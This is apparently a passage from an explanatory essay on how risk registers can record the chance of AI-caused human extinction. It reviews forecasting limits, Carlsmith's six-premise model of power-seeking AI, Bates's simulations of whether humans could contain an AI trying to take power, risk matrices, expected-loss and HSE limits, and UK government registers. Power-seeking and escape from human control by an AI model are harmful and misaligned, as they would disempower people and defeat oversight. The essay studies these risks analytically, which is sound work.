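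Their thought experiment has two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, so G's forecast for a one-in-a-million event is 10,000 times too high. For F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

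These numbers come from comparing F's advantage with the effect of luck. Call G's minimum $\varepsilon$, which is 0.01. The forecasts differ on only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions. On those questions, F's expected advantage is roughly $\varepsilon$ under the logarithmic score and $\varepsilon^2$ under the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, it shrinks to about $\varepsilon^2$ and $\varepsilon^3$. Individual scores have a variance of about 0.1, so luck moves an average of $N$ scores by about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$. For F's advantage to stand out, $N$ has to be of this order:

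$$N_{\text{log}} \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^4} = 10^8 \qquad N_{\text{Brier}} \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^6} = 10^{12}$$

The totals are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so one of them may have better luck. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out. A rough calculation then gives a total of about 100,000 questions under either rule, and only the thousand or so with a true probability below 1% would affect the comparison.

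Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose somebody gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly, none will happen. If the 1% forecasts were right, we would expect about three to happen, and there would be only a 5% chance of none. So organisers could test how people handle rare events by asking enough questions about them. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about ordinary track records, which consist mostly of likelier events, and right that the test would not transfer easily. A forecaster who was accurate about volcanoes and bank failures might still be badly wrong about AI.

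### The case for stating a number anyway

Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone makes claims about the future, and that a percentage is clearer than a word. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" has also estimated it, but listeners may take the word to mean anything from 1% to one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a judgment about risk without a number when they write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. One of their readers asked how they could be so confident about that if nobody could estimate the risk.

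People can also make useful forecasts without a neat set of past cases. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This is only one success, picked out afterwards, but it shows that a changing forecast can carry information. However, these forecasters could learn from other wars and troop build-ups, and they found out the answer within weeks, whereas forecasters of extinction have neither advantage.

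Trusting the people who have been right about AI so far is reasonable for forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, a kind of forecast Narayanan and Kapoor also think worthwhile. It helps less with extinction. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study that brought together worried and sceptical forecasters, found that progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux, meaning a question whose answer would change people's minds. Two forecasters could therefore predict the next five years of AI progress equally well and still disagree about whether AI will cause human extinction.

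The best argument for a number is that decisions depend on one even when nobody writes it down. Suppose the benefits agency turns down a standby site that would cost £100,000 and save £5 million in a long shutdown. If money is its only concern, it is acting as though the chance of such a shutdown were below 2%. The philosopher Huw Price makes a similar point in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned NASA before the launch also had no large statistical trials to rely on. Price argues that when doing nothing is just one of the options, we have to work with rough probabilities.

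This argument justifies only an upper limit on the probability, not an estimate. The agency's refusal implies a chance below 2%, but that is consistent with both 1.9% and one in a billion. A government choosing a cheap and harmless safety measure might need to know only that the risk wasn't vanishingly small. A ban on advanced AI would require much better evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would be stronger there. They argue that a state should be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people who bear them, and "forecasters said 5%" is a poor justification. They concede that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

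So their objection shows that no one has established a figure of 5% rather than 0.5% or 20%. It doesn't show that the risk is low, and a government still has to act on some view of it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

If nobody can judge the whole question reliably, people may still be able to judge smaller parts of it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided one route to catastrophe into six premises. This route involves AI systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy, and that can make plans and understand how to gain power over people. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

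| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
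| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%, which matches the bare row only by coincidence. Carlsmith's figure is for existential catastrophe, which people might survive, and it leaves out dangers such as terrorists misusing AI. It is also out of date, because in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the premises.

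Splitting the question makes disagreements easier to find. If a critic accepts every estimate except the one for the third premise, and puts that at 80%, the total doubles to about 10%, and the critic and Carlsmith know what to argue about. Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to forecast the premises themselves. In a risk register, the manager could also monitor the premises.

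Carlsmith's calculation uses the same arithmetic as the reactor calculation, but all six of his inputs are judgements, whereas the generators' failure rate comes from tests. He calls his inputs unstable and asks readers to hold them lightly. When he replaced them with low and high alternatives, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it.

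### Does a long chain give too low an answer?

In 2015, the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. According to titotal, Silver's most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent. A candidate who has survived four of them has shown himself stronger than expected, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%.

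Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy, and critics suspected Carlsmith of making it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares called 5% "much too low" and gave his own estimate of about 77%, from three stages that he put at 85%, 95% and 95%. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objected to Carlsmith's framing, which asked what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Lifland thought it might be more revealing to ask what would have to go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Each framing produces a low probability for the outcome that requires every item on its list, which is catastrophe in Carlsmith's and safety in Lifland's.

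Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He acknowledged that people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and that they dislike giving very high probabilities, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. He also treated his figure as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is only weakly reassuring, because he already knew his earlier answer.

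Shortening the chain can make an estimate too high. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, a person who considers only the final outcome may forget some of them. Having many steps doesn't make an estimate too low if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, so a chain can produce a high estimate when its author is confident at every stage.

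### Bates's simulations

Carlsmith multiplied together a single probability for each premise. Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, asked what happens when those probabilities are uncertain, and surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using questions modelled on Carlsmith's. The questions set no deadline for the catastrophe and assumed that somebody would invent artificial general intelligence, so the results are not an update of Carlsmith's 5%.

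Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the picks. Just over half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates's best estimate was the geometric mean of the results, 1.6%.

A smaller example shows why the results bunch at the low end. Suppose there are only two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, and the product of the averages is 25%. The four possible combinations give products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of these are below 10%, because one low step is enough to make the product low. The geometric mean of the four products is 9%.

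Yet the four results average 25%, and a risk register needs this average because a manager who thought the four combinations equally likely should give the event a 25% probability. The 9% is a typical result, not the overall probability. Similarly, Bates's 1.6% can't replace the 18.7% as the overall chance of catastrophe. Bates accepts that readers could dispute whether 1.6% would be fair betting odds, and puts the simple average of the simulated risks at perhaps 15%.

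The method also treats each respondent's answers as unrelated. Someone who expects AI to be hard to align may also expect it to be hard to contain, and mixing their answers with other people's removes that correlation. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" if the inputs are correlated.

The simulations are more useful for showing how the uncertainty is distributed. In Bates's results, an average of 15% means that the risk is probably small but might be enormous, rather than moderate for almost everyone in every plausible future. Finding out which is true would be worth a lot of money, and Bates suggests preparing a separate plan for each case. The most informative step to study was whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power. Respondents put the chance of failure at 57% on average, and self-described experts put it at 76%.

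### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even an excellent calculation might contain a mistake. Let $q$ be the chance that the argument behind an estimate is flawed. Ord and colleagues point out that a report gives only $r$, the risk of catastrophe if its argument is sound. If $s$ is the risk when the argument is flawed, the overall risk is:

$$(1-q)\,r + q\,s$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that, if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the risk, which makes the overall risk about a thousand times what the report claimed.

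A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. They also describe a safety argument that put the risk of a New York particle collider destroying the planet below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. It did contain a mistake, which nobody noticed until the collider had run for five years. The corrected calculation still gave a tiny risk.

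The correction can raise or lower a figure like 5%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the reasoning behind it is unsound. The overall figure would be 4.2% if the risk in that case were 1%, and 8% if it were 20%. The correction is proportionally much larger for people who are sure that AI is harmless. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million, but admits a 10% chance that their reasoning is flawed and a 1% risk if it is, should put the overall risk at about 0.1%.

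The formula can't justify the 5%, because somebody has to guess the new inputs as well. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong. So a forecaster who follows this advice carefully will always end up with a judgement.

### Strength of knowledge

Terje Aven, a risk researcher, proposes recording the strength of the knowledge behind a probability alongside the probability itself. In the version he developed with Roger Flage, an assessor checks whether the assumptions are reasonable, whether there is plenty of reliable and relevant data, whether experts broadly agree, and whether people understand the process well enough to have models that predict accurately. The knowledge is strong if all four conditions hold, weak if one or more clearly fails, and moderate otherwise.

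The invented data centre and the bare row compare as follows:

| Question | Data centre shutdown, 3% | AI-caused extinction, 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assumptions? | Yes: present controls keep working, and staff test them | Unknown, because the row states none |
| Reliable, relevant data? | Yes: fault logs and records from similar sites | No past cases, and only indirect evidence from today's AI systems |
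| Do experts agree? | Broadly | No |
| Good models? | Yes, for cooling and power supply | None that anyone has tested against outcomes |
| Strength of knowledge | Strong | Weak |

Like the Cabinet Office's confidence ratings for the national register, this rating shows a manager how much a figure might change. New evidence could change the 5% much more than the agency's 3%.

A weak rating doesn't justify either lowering the 5% or choosing it in the first place. titotal imagines a man called Ed who is asked for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks 99% confidence in safety would be arrogant, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Ed has treated his ignorance as evidence that the volcano is dangerous. Anyone who assigns 5% to AI extinction because it sounds modest may be making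 the same mistake, though for AI there is no scientific estimate to correct it with.

An organisation can also rate each premise of an argument separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, such as whether AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones and whether they will seek power to achieve them. It then reviews the evidence for each claim. A manager might rate the knowledge behind the incentive to build AI agents as strong, since companies already sell them, and the knowledge behind permanent disempowerment as weak. The 5% would still be weakly supported, because a product can't have better support than its least certain factor, but the organisation would know which premise to investigate first.

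## What happens when the number is scored or multiplied by the loss?

Managers usually combine a likelihood with the size of the loss. In some registers they multiply a score for each, and in others they multiply the probability by the number of deaths or the cost. The two methods can give opposite results for extinction. The tournament experts' 3% by 2100 comes to 0.195% over five years if the risk is the same every year. At that likelihood, multiplying scores puts AI-caused extinction below a small accident, whereas multiplying by deaths puts it above almost everything else in the register.

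### Multiplying the scores

The benefits agency multiplies a likelihood score by an impact score. On the national register's scales, a 0.195% chance scores 1 and extinction scores 5, the maximum, so the product is 5. An accident with a 2% chance of killing 40 people scores 3 for likelihood and 2 ("limited") for impact, so it ranks higher, with a product of 6. The agency tolerates any score up to 8, so it would leave the extinction risk untreated. No risk with a likelihood score of 1 could need treatment under that rule, however many people it might kill.

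The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) plots its scores on a grid and doesn't multiply them. Its scales are logarithmic, which means that each step up multiplies the quantity instead of adding a fixed amount. Each likelihood band is five times the previous one, and the bands for deaths go up by about the same factor:

| Impact score | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 |
| 2 | 9–40 |
| 3 | 41–200 |
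| 4 | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | More than 1,000 |

Let $L$ be the likelihood score and $I$ the impact score. Raising either by one makes the risk about five times as large, so the expected number of deaths is roughly proportional to:

$$5^L \times 5^I = 5^{L+I}$$

A manager who wants to compare expected deaths should therefore add the scores. Extinction would then get 6 and the accident 5, which is the right order. But a one-point gap makes the extinction risk look five times as large, when it is about 20 million times as large (16 million expected deaths against 0.8).

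Most of the remaining error comes from the top impact band, which starts just above 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit. The 2026 edition has probably kept this threshold, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists up to 200 deaths for a "moderate" impact, as in 2023. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, more than 8 million times the threshold. The register mainly counts harm within the UK, but the UK's population alone, about 69 million, is 69,000 times the threshold. If more bands were added, each starting at five times the one below, the death of everyone on Earth would score 14.

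An explosion with a 0.1% chance of killing 1,500 people would fall in the same cell as extinction. This is somewhat reasonable for emergency planning, because the government uses the register to decide what hospitals, police forces and stockpiles must be able to cope with, and extinction would leave nobody to respond. The scale becomes misleading when an organisation uses it to decide which disasters to prevent.

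The lowest likelihood band causes a similar problem because it covers every probability below 0.2%. Suppose a safety programme cut the five-year chance of extinction from 0.195% to 0.0195%. The row would score 5 both before and after, so the register would show no benefit. Cutting the chance of the small accident from 2% to 0.9% would lower its score from 6 to 4. A manager who judged spending by the change in scores would therefore fund the accident measure over the safety programme.

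### Cox's analysis of risk matrices

These faults also affect how matrices rate other risks. Cox (2008) analyzed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It may give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression, or rate the smaller risk higher.

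Risk matrices do worst when the more harmful risks are also the less probable ones. Their ratings can then be "worse than useless", meaning less accurate than random guesses. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that this pattern is quite common, because many organisations face both frequent small losses and rare large ones.

A matrix can do worse than chance. For example, suppose it has two bands on each axis, divided at a probability of 50% and a loss of £50 million. It rates a risk "low" if both values are below their boundaries and "medium" if only one is above.

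| Chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | £35 million | Low | £14 million |
| 10% | £65 million | Medium | £6.5 million |
| 65% | £10 million | Medium | £6.5 million |

The first risk has more than twice the expected loss of either of the others, yet the matrix gives it the lowest rating. The matrix is therefore wrong in both comparisons, which is worse than the roughly 50% accuracy expected from tossing a coin.

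Cox also argues that nobody can objectively assign uncertain consequences to a severity category, so two people may give opposite ratings to the same risk. Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control. One assessor might score the most probable result, a costly shutdown, at 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, a product of 8. Another might score the worst result, extinction, at 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, a product of 5. The national register's rule would probably favour the first assessor, because it excludes highly unlikely extremes.

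The Delphi study of AI risks had the same difficulty. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms in their top severity category may not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the category's threshold of 1 million. Averaging the severity levels also hid differences between risks. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, although the experts put the probability of catastrophe at 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second.

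Cox concludes that organisations should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them. He adds that organisations can't use the categories to decide how to divide money between countermeasures, since the categories contain no information about what each measure would achieve. Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company, suggests spending less time debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4, and more time working out how accidents might happen and whether the critical controls are reliable. For the extinction row, this would mean checking a developer's ability to shut down a system, for example, before arguing over the 5%.

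### Multiplying by the number of deaths

An organisation can avoid scores altogether by multiplying the probability by the loss. For the tournament experts' figure:

$$0.00195 \times 8.2 \text{ billion} \approx 16 \text{ million}$$

The figure of 16 million deaths is an average over two possibilities: a 0.195% chance that AI kills everyone and a 99.805% chance that it doesn't. It doesn't mean that anyone expects 16 million people to die.

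| Estimate | Chance of extinction from AI | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts, 3% by 2100 spread evenly | 0.195% in five years | 16 million |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 spread evenly | 0.024% in five years | 2 million |
| Superforecasters' separate forecast for 2030 | 0.0001% in about eight years | 8,200 |

Even the superforecasters' figure of 2 million expected deaths would dominate an ordinary register. A disaster with a 25% chance would have to kill about 8 million people to equal it. If an organisation were willing to spend £2 million to prevent one death, the experts' figure would justify spending up to £32 trillion to remove the risk, roughly ten times the UK's annual GDP.

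The 8.2 billion figure is not in serious doubt, so nearly all the uncertainty in the result comes from the probability. The last two rows of the table come from the same group of forecasters, but one result is about 240 times the other because the larger one assumes that the risk is spread evenly until 2100. A disaster with a 10% chance of killing 100,000 people, which is 10,000 expected deaths, would rank far below extinction on the larger figure and slightly above it on the smaller. The order of the largest risks therefore depends on the probability of extinction, which has the least evidence behind it of any input.

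### Should a small probability decide?

The case for accepting the result is that extinction would be an enormous loss, so a large expected loss is no reason to distrust the calculation. People also don't normally ignore a probability of 0.195%, or about 1 in 500, and engineers routinely work to prevent far less probable failures. Ignoring all risks below some cut-off also leads to odd results. If a manager ignored everything under 0.2%, the register would leave out twenty independent disasters with a 0.195% chance each, even though the chance that at least one will happen is nearly 4%.

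Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives some support to this view. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* accepts that uncertainty and precaution might sometimes require decision-makers to focus more on a hazard's consequences than on its likelihood. It also says that society regards some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme.

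The same guide reports an argument against basing decisions on the worst case. Critics say that rules designed to protect every individual often lead regulators to make decisions about unrealistic scenarios. They argue that regulators then overestimate risks, alarm the public and impose costs out of proportion to the benefits.

Expected loss has another weakness when the probability is a guess. Even at one in a billion, extinction would mean 8.2 expected deaths, ten times as many as the small accident. Nobody can tell by intuition whether a speculative disaster has a chance of one in a billion or one in a trillion, so anyone who could describe a route to extinction could claim the safety budget. Opponents could do the same, and the decision would then depend on whose guess was larger. If they guessed that banning advanced AI would raise the chance of extinction from some other cause by 0.001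 percentage points, perhaps by delaying a defence against pandemics, the ban would add 82,000 expected deaths.

This objection is very strong against probabilities invented to make a point. It is weaker against the tournament's figures, which are still judgements but came from months of argument among people who took the question seriously. A manager could reasonably treat 16 million expected deaths as a reason to investigate the risk further, without using the figure to allocate the budget. That requires knowing how much a given measure would reduce the probability. A programme that removed a thousandth of the experts' 0.195% would save about 16,000 expected lives, but nobody knows how to measure such a small change.

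HSE treats cost-benefit analysis as only one of several factors in a decision. Ziosi and colleagues say it is poorly suited to safety-critical and highly uncertain settings because it doesn't account well for unquantifiable harms or effects on the public good. They mention robust decision making as one alternative. Planners use it for climate and disaster risks, testing each option against many plausible futures and looking for one that performs acceptably across them. A government could use this method to compare AI policies without first agreeing on a p(doom).

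ISO 31000 does not advise organisations to prioritise risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm, although Saeri and colleagues say in their introduction that it does. An organisation may choose expected loss as its criterion, but the standard doesn't require it. Even NIST's definition of risk, which combines probability and magnitude, doesn't imply that spending should be proportional to expected harm. That rule is doubtful because a risk that is twice as large may be much harder to reduce.

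### Limits that tighten as the death toll rises

Safety regulators often set limits in advance instead of ranking risks against each other. HSE's guide divides risks into three regions. It normally rules out an unacceptable risk whatever its benefits. People may tolerate a risk in the middle region in return for benefits if those responsible reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. A broadly acceptable risk usually needs no further action.

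HSE suggests that a person's yearly chance of death from a risk is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, for members of the public who bear the risk in the wider interest of society, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Extinction would kill everybody, so its yearly probability is also each person's yearly chance of dying from it.

HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once, because a disaster can be intolerable to society even if each individual's risk is low. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. Regulators often draw such limits as a line on an FN diagram, a graph of how frequently accidents kill at least $N$ people. The simplest way of extending HSE's point to other death tolls is to lower the permitted frequency in proportion:

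$$F(N) = \frac{1}{5{,}000} \times \frac{50}{N} = \frac{0.01}{N}$$

For 500 deaths, the limit is 1 in 50,000 a year. For 8.2 billion, it is about 1 in 820 billion. Multiplying each frequency by its death toll gives 0.01 deaths a year, so this line is an expected-loss test with a fixed limit.

Here are four of the published estimates compared with both limits:

| Estimate | Average chance per year | Limit for an individual | Times above the extended line |
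|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger's minimum, 10% in ten years | 1 in 95 | Unacceptable | 8.6 billion |
| Tournament experts, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,560 | Unacceptable | 320 million |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,500 | Tolerable if reduced as far as practicable | 40 million |
| Superforecasters, 0.0001% by 2030 | 1 in 8 million | Broadly acceptable | 100,000 |

The individual limits lead to three different verdicts, so an organisation using them would have to decide which estimate to believe. Every estimate in the table far exceeds the extended line, as does every other published median for AI-caused extinction discussed so far.

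HSE never meant its limit to reach this far. It based the figure on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements and a discussion in Parliament. HSE says the criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. They are guidelines to interpret with common sense. Even for chemical sites, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* states that its policy is not to enforce risk reduction where the only concern is the risk to society as a whole. (COMAH is the set of British rules on major accident hazards.)

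The slope of the line is also a choice. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria*, an article from a testing and consultancy firm, says that a steeper line reflects a stronger aversion to accidents that kill many people, and that regulators' criteria vary widely. If the permitted frequency fell with the square of the death toll, the limit for extinction would be about 160 million times lower still. HSE notes that people have no agreed way to weigh some relevant concerns, such as the fear of irreversible harm to future generations.

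All the estimates fail, which might still be helpful, because a government could conclude that the risk was too high without first settling the dispute between experts and superforecasters. But that conclusion would come almost entirely from the size of the loss and the choice of line. The likelihood would affect it only if somebody could show that the chance was below about 1 in a trillion a year, and nobody could, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would be far greater than that.

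A test that every estimate fails also can't guide risk treatment. If new controls cut the experts' estimate by a factor of 1,000, the risk would still be 320,000 times the threshold. The organisation couldn't tell from the test whether it had done enough, or which of two policies was better. It would need another criterion, such as whether it had taken every reasonably practicable precaution, which it could apply without knowing whether the probability was 3% or 0.38%.

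### Numerical limits for advanced AI

Some researchers want AI developers to set numerical limits for specific kinds of harm, as other industries do. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples from Koessler and colleagues. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

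AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A developer might tighten security once its model can give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. Ziosi and colleagues object that such a threshold shows that harm is possible but often leaves out outside factors, such as how many people want to make a pathogen. A developer also has difficulty justifying how strict its safeguards should be when the threshold isn't linked to a specific harm.

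Several proposals would connect the two through quantitative risk tiers and models of how harm might happen. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model enables an outbreak killing more than 1,000 people. The developer expects five groups a year to try to start one, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without the model. The limit allows the model to add 2 in 100,000 to each group's chance, tripling it to 3 in 100,000. Testers can then study whether people with access to the model are three times as likely to succeed.

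The calculation makes the developer's assumptions visible, but the result is only as reliable as those assumptions. For example, if 50 groups tried each year instead of five, the model could raise each group's chance by only a fifth before the developer reached its limit. For extinction, the developer would also have to estimate how an outbreak or other disaster could go on to kill everyone, with no comparable cases to learn from.

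Developers would also have to agree on what the limit applied to. If ten companies each accepted a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of the same disaster, the combined annual chance would be about 1 in 1,000. Some developers measure only marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total can then rise without anybody noticing. If each new model added 10% to the risk from the previous one, each increase might look modest, but after ten models the risk would be 2.6 times its original level.

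Other harms are difficult to put into numbers. Some researchers have proposed thresholds for discrimination, deception and economic harm, while others doubt that anyone can express damage to people's rights as a frequency and a severity. Ziosi and colleagues also cite proposals to involve the public in choosing the limits, for instance through panels that represent different groups. The aviation and nuclear limits protect passengers and neighbours whom a regulator can identify and consult, but a limit on the risk of extinction would affect everyone, including people in countries that have no say over the developer.

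## How do governments and AI developers record this risk now?

The British government, the European Union, some US states and the leading AI developers all keep or require records of the risks from advanced AI. None of them appears to have published a likelihood for human extinction. Their records mostly describe what AI systems can do or rate a narrower risk in words, so a manager has no official percentage to copy into a row on AI-caused human extinction.

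### Why AI is missing from Britain's chart

AI does not appear on the main chart of Britain's National Risk Register, where the government gives each risk a percentage band for likelihood. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Chronic risks are continuous problems that wear away the economy, security or way of life over many years. Acute risks are separate events that call for an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack.

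The division dates from 2023, when the Cabinet Office (2023) limited the register to discrete events to make it more useful to emergency planners. That year's edition was also the first in which the government officially classed AI as a security threat, according to the technology news site CSO (*UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security*, 2023). The edition mentioned disinformation and possible harm to the economy but did not assess the threat in detail.

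Extinction fits neither group well. If an engineered pathogen killed everyone within a year, that would be an event requiring an emergency response. But officials assess only the reasonable worst case for each risk, so they don't chart a separate pandemic scenario with no survivors. A low probability alone wouldn't keep extinction off the chart, because the lowest likelihood band covers everything under 0.2%. If extinction instead followed decades of growing dependence on AI, in which people gradually lost control, it would be the result of a chronic risk, which the government doesn't score.

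AI does affect the chart indirectly. Whenever officials update the register, the people responsible for each risk have to show how chronic risks such as AI make that risk worse. The 2026 edition added cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water companies and police systems, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that each has a 5% to 25% likelihood and a moderate impact. The government says AI can make cyber attacks faster and allow less skilled people to launch them, so those percentages presumably include some risk from AI, though the published scores don't show how much.

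*Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, the Cabinet Office's press release about the new edition, describes the register as a planning tool that is not intended as a prediction. This is a fair reason to leave out AI-caused extinction, because a hospital can prepare for a water shortage whether or not AI caused it, but there is no equivalent preparation for extinction. It is a weaker reason to leave out loss of control over AI, which people might survive and could perhaps reverse if they had a plan.

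### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK government assesses AI in a companion document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* (July 2025), which covers 26 chronic risks. It gives none of them a likelihood score, on the grounds that their "systemic and enduring nature" makes traditional probabilistic assessment less effective. Officials reviewed the evidence on each risk, held workshops about possible futures, and mapped which risks were most likely to affect one another.

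This reasoning works well for many of the harms in the AI entry. For example, the entry warns that AI systems trained on biased data can make unfair decisions. That already happens, so its likelihood over the next five years is 100%, and an official would learn more by asking how many decisions are unfair and whom they harm. The reasoning works less well for a sudden disaster, such as someone using AI to make a biological weapon. That either happens within five years or it doesn't, so an estimate of its likelihood would be as meaningful as the estimates for other attacks.

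The AI entry is four pages long and concentrates on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Its main contents are:

| Part of the entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Current harms and concerns | Bias, tampering with training data, privacy, copyright, disinformation, cyber attacks, fraud, child abuse images, job losses, inequality, energy use |
| Short-term prospects | More distrust of government and the media; easier access for malicious people, especially to open-source models |
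| Longer-term uncertainties | How many jobs AI will displace or create; an AI arms race that makes global agreement harder |
| Example mitigations | The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government; a health service AI laboratory; a laboratory for AI security research |
| Links to other risks | Organised crime, fraud, cyber attacks, misinformation, and the use of AI to design biological weapons |

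The entry doesn't mention extinction or loss of control, although it warns that AI may advance faster than safety measures. Its link between AI and biological weapons is the closest it comes to describing a route to extinction. The national register gives chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks their own scores as acute risks, so the government has scored part of the danger under another heading.

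The method may also discourage people from considering extinction. The government suggests that organisations hold workshops where they pick several chronic risks, imagine how these might combine, and trace the consequences over 20 years or more. It recommends starting with a session in which nobody rejects an idea as too improbable. But it also advises facilitators to steer discussions away from utopian and dystopian extremes, because the future will most likely be a mixture of good and bad. A participant could therefore suggest extinction in the first session, only for the group to drop it soon afterwards.

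Officials apply a stricter rule on likelihood to everyday AI projects, such as a department buying a chatbot, than to the national entry on AI. The Cabinet Office tells project teams to compare the severity and likelihood of each risk with their organisation's risk appetite before they plan any treatment.

### The science department's register

Britain also has a register devoted to AI. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not commit to including them. He said that the AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) covers the full range of AI risks to the UK, including loss-of-control scenarios, but he gave no likelihoods. The government published the new National Risk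 Register five months later, and loss of control was not among the additions it announced.

DSIT had promised to publish its register. When an MP asked early in 2024 how many risks it contained, DSIT (2024) gave no number but said that publication would begin that spring. Neither an edition of the register nor any of its likelihoods appears to be public.

The minister Saqib Bhatti (2024) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that a team called the Central AI Risk Function owns the register, assesses and monitors the risks, and identifies an owner in government for each one. DSIT itself handles mitigations that involve several departments. The register therefore already has the owners and regular monitoring that the bare row lacks. The House of Lords Library adds that the team works with the AI Security Institute to reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks, which suggests that officials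 estimate likelihood in some form.

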